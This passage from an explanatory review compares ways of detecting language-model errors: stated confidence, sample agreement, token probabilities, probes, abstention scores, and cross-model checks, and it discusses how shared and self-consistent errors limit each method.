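In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues found a much larger advantage for stated confidence. On 99 trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further answers. These figures are very uncertain because one model made only eight errors and the other nine. Combining the two signals was not reliably better than using stated confidence alone.

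They also checked by hand every answer that had been automatically marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Claude's 12 were right answers, marked wrong for reasons such as giving a fuller form of a name. When a confident right answer is marked wrong, it counts as an error that came without a low-confidence warning. Marking mistakes can therefore make low confidence seem a less reliable warning than it is, especially for accurate models, which make few real errors.

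On difficult questions, even the ranking of the signals can depend on the measure used to compare them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). But stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. Averaged over every possible cut-off, 30% of the answers kept using stated confidence were wrong, compared with 44% using agreement. With so few questions, these differences are all uncertain, and the paper concludes that no single signal is reliable enough to decide when to abstain.

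Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement across ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but this result is not a useful guide to how well agreement identifies wrong answers. The score counts how many of the ten samples were correct, so computing it requires the answer key, which a user looking for errors does not have.

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may also help identify wrong answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their work from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and effort. High effort ratings often predicted failure better than low confidence ratings, especially on reasoning tasks. Ratings of ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that mainly required recall.

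Using the best scale for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers chose the best scale using the same results. Effort outperformed confidence often enough to be worth asking about, and doing so adds only one line to the prompt.

### Abstention in the newest models

Public tests of the strongest models of late 2026 more often report abstention than stated confidence. Saying "I don't know" is the plainest way for a model to report low confidence, but it leaves no answer to grade, so these tests can't show how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

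*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower it. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported at its launch in November 2025 that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

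Scores have risen a great deal since then. Around September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. In early December 2026, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. Easier questions do not explain the higher top score, because the new version, launched in October, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

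The published figures also suggest that the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, was more likely than Claude Fable 5.1 to hold back when it could not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 12 out of every 21 questions it did not get right, or 57%. For Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% right and a score of 43, the same calculation gives about 24 out of 33, or 73%.

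Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. In early December 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third, at 8%. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also gets many questions right.

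## Wrong answers given with high confidence

A user who checks only low-confidence answers will miss every error that a model makes with high confidence. Sometimes the model states high confidence even though it assigns the answer a low probability or gives different answers when asked again. A user who can see those signals could still catch the error. In other cases, all of these signals indicate confidence because the model has learned a falsehood or drawn the wrong conclusion from the text it was given. The user then needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

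### Doubt that stated confidence leaves out

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured both the confidence models stated and the probability they gave to the letter they chose, on the same answers. Five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters got 16% to 29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to their chosen letter.

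Llama 3.2 3B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.625 for stated confidence but only 0.085 for token probability, so the probabilities would have shown that the model was mostly guessing. Gemma 3 4B is a worse case because its token probabilities were also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.497.

The measured gap between confidence and accuracy may be somewhat too large, because the marking program looked for the right letter only at the start of a reply or of its last line. On another test, it marked as wrong most replies that gave reasoning before the answer. The gap between the two confidence signals is the safer result because it doesn't depend on marking. On four easier tests, that gap was small, and neither signal was consistently higher. The models are small and were working close to the limit of their ability, so this is weak evidence about the leading models.

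Activations can also reveal errors that are hard to detect from the output. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), internal probes distinguished reasoning that contained an error from matching reasoning without one, with an AUROC above 0.98. The best signal from the output scored at least 0.30 lower. But when the reasoning did contain an error, the probes could barely predict whether the final answer would be wrong.

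### When every signal is high

Suppose someone asks which human structure is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The right answer is "none", but many texts name the Great Wall of China. If 80% of the relevant training text repeats the myth, ten samples from a calibrated base model will all repeat it only 11% of the time. If post-training then raises the myth's probability from 80% to 98%, all ten will repeat it 82% of the time. When all ten repeat it, sampling agreement is 100% and semantic entropy is 0, so neither measure flags the answer. Taking a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats the myth.

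TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about misconceptions, tests for such errors. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original TruthfulQA study.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The table gives the average AUROC across four models and two datasets for separating each type of error from correct answers.

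| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Internal probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy's score of 0.46 follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They included only errors on which all the samples agreed, so no right answer could show more agreement, and some showed less. If 80% of right answers also had full agreement, the AUROC would be 0.40. The other rows are more informative because P(True) and the probe still picked out some of the repeated errors, so another signal can show some doubt even when all the samples agree.

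Models often repeat a wrong answer when sampled a few more times. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

A model can also infer a wrong answer from misleading evidence. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that sees only that clause will apply the word's ordinary meaning, because no other meaning seems as likely.

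Wu and Xiao ran a controlled test with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when a familiar word had a new meaning, compared with 4.2% when words had their usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% and 14.8% wrong, respectively.

DeepSeek's first answer was wrong on 229 of the 761 questions, and on 93 of those, all ten further samples repeated the same error. Taking a majority vote left 65% of the errors on redefined words uncorrected, compared with 43% on ordinary words. For detecting errors on redefined words, disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.56 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46.

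This result supports the prediction that evidence favouring one wrong answer produces confident errors. Such tests can be circular, but this one avoids that because Wu and Xiao chose which words to redefine before any model answered. Another model drafted the answer key, but when two models checked 20 of these questions against the definitions, both agreed with the key on 18.

### Why common answers attract confidence

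Research on human judgement offers an explanation. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) proposed that people choosing between two answers bring a sample of considerations to mind, and that their confidence depends on how consistently the sample supports their choice. In this model, confidence is in effect an estimate of how likely they would be to choose the same answer again. People who share a culture or an education share many of these considerations, so they tend to favour the same answer.

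Suppose that each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring the popular answer, and that each person thinks of five and goes with the majority. About 84% of people will pick the popular answer, and on average 77% of their considerations will support it. For the rest, an average of only 64% will support their choice. People who choose the popular answer will therefore be more confident, whether or not it is true.

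This would explain why, on questions that most people get wrong, people are surer of their wrong answers than their right ones. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) found this for general knowledge, and Koriat (2011) found it for judgements about what people saw. When Koriat (2018) chose questions covering the full range of difficulty, confidence formed a U-shaped curve, high both where nearly everyone was right and where nearly everyone was wrong.

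The correlation between confidence and accuracy can also change direction within a single memory task. In *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, DeSoto and Roediger had people study words from several categories, then say which words they recognised and how sure they were. Confidence rose with accuracy for words that had been on the list, but the same procedure and materials also produced negative correlations. This could happen because a word like "robin" may feel familiar even if it was missing from a list of birds.

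Sampling agreement, the nearest equivalent in a language model, should fail in the same way when training or the prompt favours a wrong answer. Stated confidence may not follow this pattern, because it is often only loosely related to agreement.

### Overconfidence and true reversal

An overconfident model can still be right more often when it is more confident. Its confidence is reversed only if its more confident answers are more likely to be wrong, which gives an AUROC below 0.5. Many results described as "confidently wrong" show only overconfidence. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), Apple's on-device model stated about 99% confidence on average, with an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics. Because both values are slightly above 0.5, high confidence from this model is almost uninformative but isn't a sign of error.

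High agreement among a model's samples can make a correct answer only slightly more likely. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding reports that GPT-4.1's most common answer to graduate-level science questions was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The correlation between agreement and correctness was weak but positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

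In a few cases, models are more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness?" and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42 attempts. Confidence correlated negatively with correctness for GPT-4o (−0.27), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14). DeepSeek was overconfident, averaging 88% confidence, but its correlation was about zero. Claude Fable 5 had a weak positive correlation.

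Lee chose these texts because they go against stereotype, so they resemble Koriat's misleading questions. The result shows that reversal can happen in recent models, but three texts are too few to estimate how often.

Reversal can also occur on an ordinary test. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.47 across 192,512 MMLU-Pro answers from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Of the quarter of answers with the highest P(True), 32.1% were right, compared with 35.4% of all answers. This is a slight reversal in a very small model. Larger reversals have been found in particular settings, such as when Li and colleagues measured a model's certainty just before it began to reason.

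Someone who knew that a model was wrong more often when it was more confident could treat high confidence as a sign of error. But finding that out takes graded answers to similar questions, so high confidence alone is not a reason to think an answer is wrong.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may give a wrong answer with high confidence even though it gives the right one when the prompt is slightly different. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in three steps:

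1. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in six attempts out of six.
2. They put the same questions in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the answers that were now wrong.
3. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of errors scored above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones on each certainty measure. Right answers were still more certain overall, so higher certainty did not generally indicate an error. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. The most confident 20% or so of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

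Simhi and colleagues found that the sets of confident errors from two different contexts overlapped far more than chance would predict. For Mistral on trivia, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Sampling worked worst of the methods Simhi and colleagues tried for filtering out these errors. Asking a question again in the same context tends to produce the same error. Asking it in a plain new conversation would expose many of these errors, since the model had answered the same questions correctly with another prompt. It would not expose the Great Wall myth, which a model may repeat in any context. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded such errors.

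### Errors that several models share

Asking a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

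If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4.2%, so the second model catches only 58% of the first one's errors instead of 90%.

Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read the models' verdicts and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example, that difference would lower the shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both models' error rates at the original correlation would lower them to 2.0%. Changing family made little difference in the actual tests. Two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% and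 8.9%. For a user choosing a second model, its accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

Accurate models may also have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate models. In Wu and Xiao's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed 29% of them.

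Adding more models brings less than their number suggests. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Forecasts are no better. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical between people.

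Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. The difference is partly because they counted only errors that both models made in every sample, whereas Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer to the same question. Overlap also depends on the questions. Two models are more likely to make the same error when a question invites a misconception or misreading than when they are guessing at an obscure fact. Multiple-choice tests also make overlap more likely because they offer few wrong answers.

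### Which checks are independent

Asking the same model again is the least independent check, and weighting its repeated answers by confidence doesn't solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven such methods with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain majority vote. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between samples is a simple improvement. Ding found that GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same when the options were reordered for only 56% of questions, so some of its agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content.

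A vote among different models is more independent but can still be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one.

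A second model can still help if it does more than vote. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer, then combined a probe of its activations with a probe of the original model's. This raised the average AUROC for detecting repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a large model from another family helped most (0.879), but a large model from the same family helped nearly as much (0.869).

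Retrieval gives the model text from outside its training, but that text may repeat what the model already learned. A web search about the Great Wall, for example, may return the same myth. A document that settles the question is far more useful. In Wu and Xiao's test, the source's own definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek wrote the definitions from what it already knew, its accuracy was 71%, because they corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong.

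The model also needs to receive the right passage. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with real contracts, retrieval found the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Even with the definition, about half of the errors remained. A clause that uses "Trademarks" in a special sense gives no sign that a definition is missing, so neither the model nor the user has a reason to search again.

Checking a model's answers for contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that has firmly learned a falsehood will accept it and reject its opposite, so this check can't distinguish its answers from correct ones.

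Running a program on test cases, repeating a calculation or reading the whole contract can also fail, but usually for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In the earlier example, if such a check misses 10% of errors independently of the model, both miss only 1% of false claims. If the check is instead a second model that is just as accurate but shares some of the first one's mistakes, both miss 4.2%.
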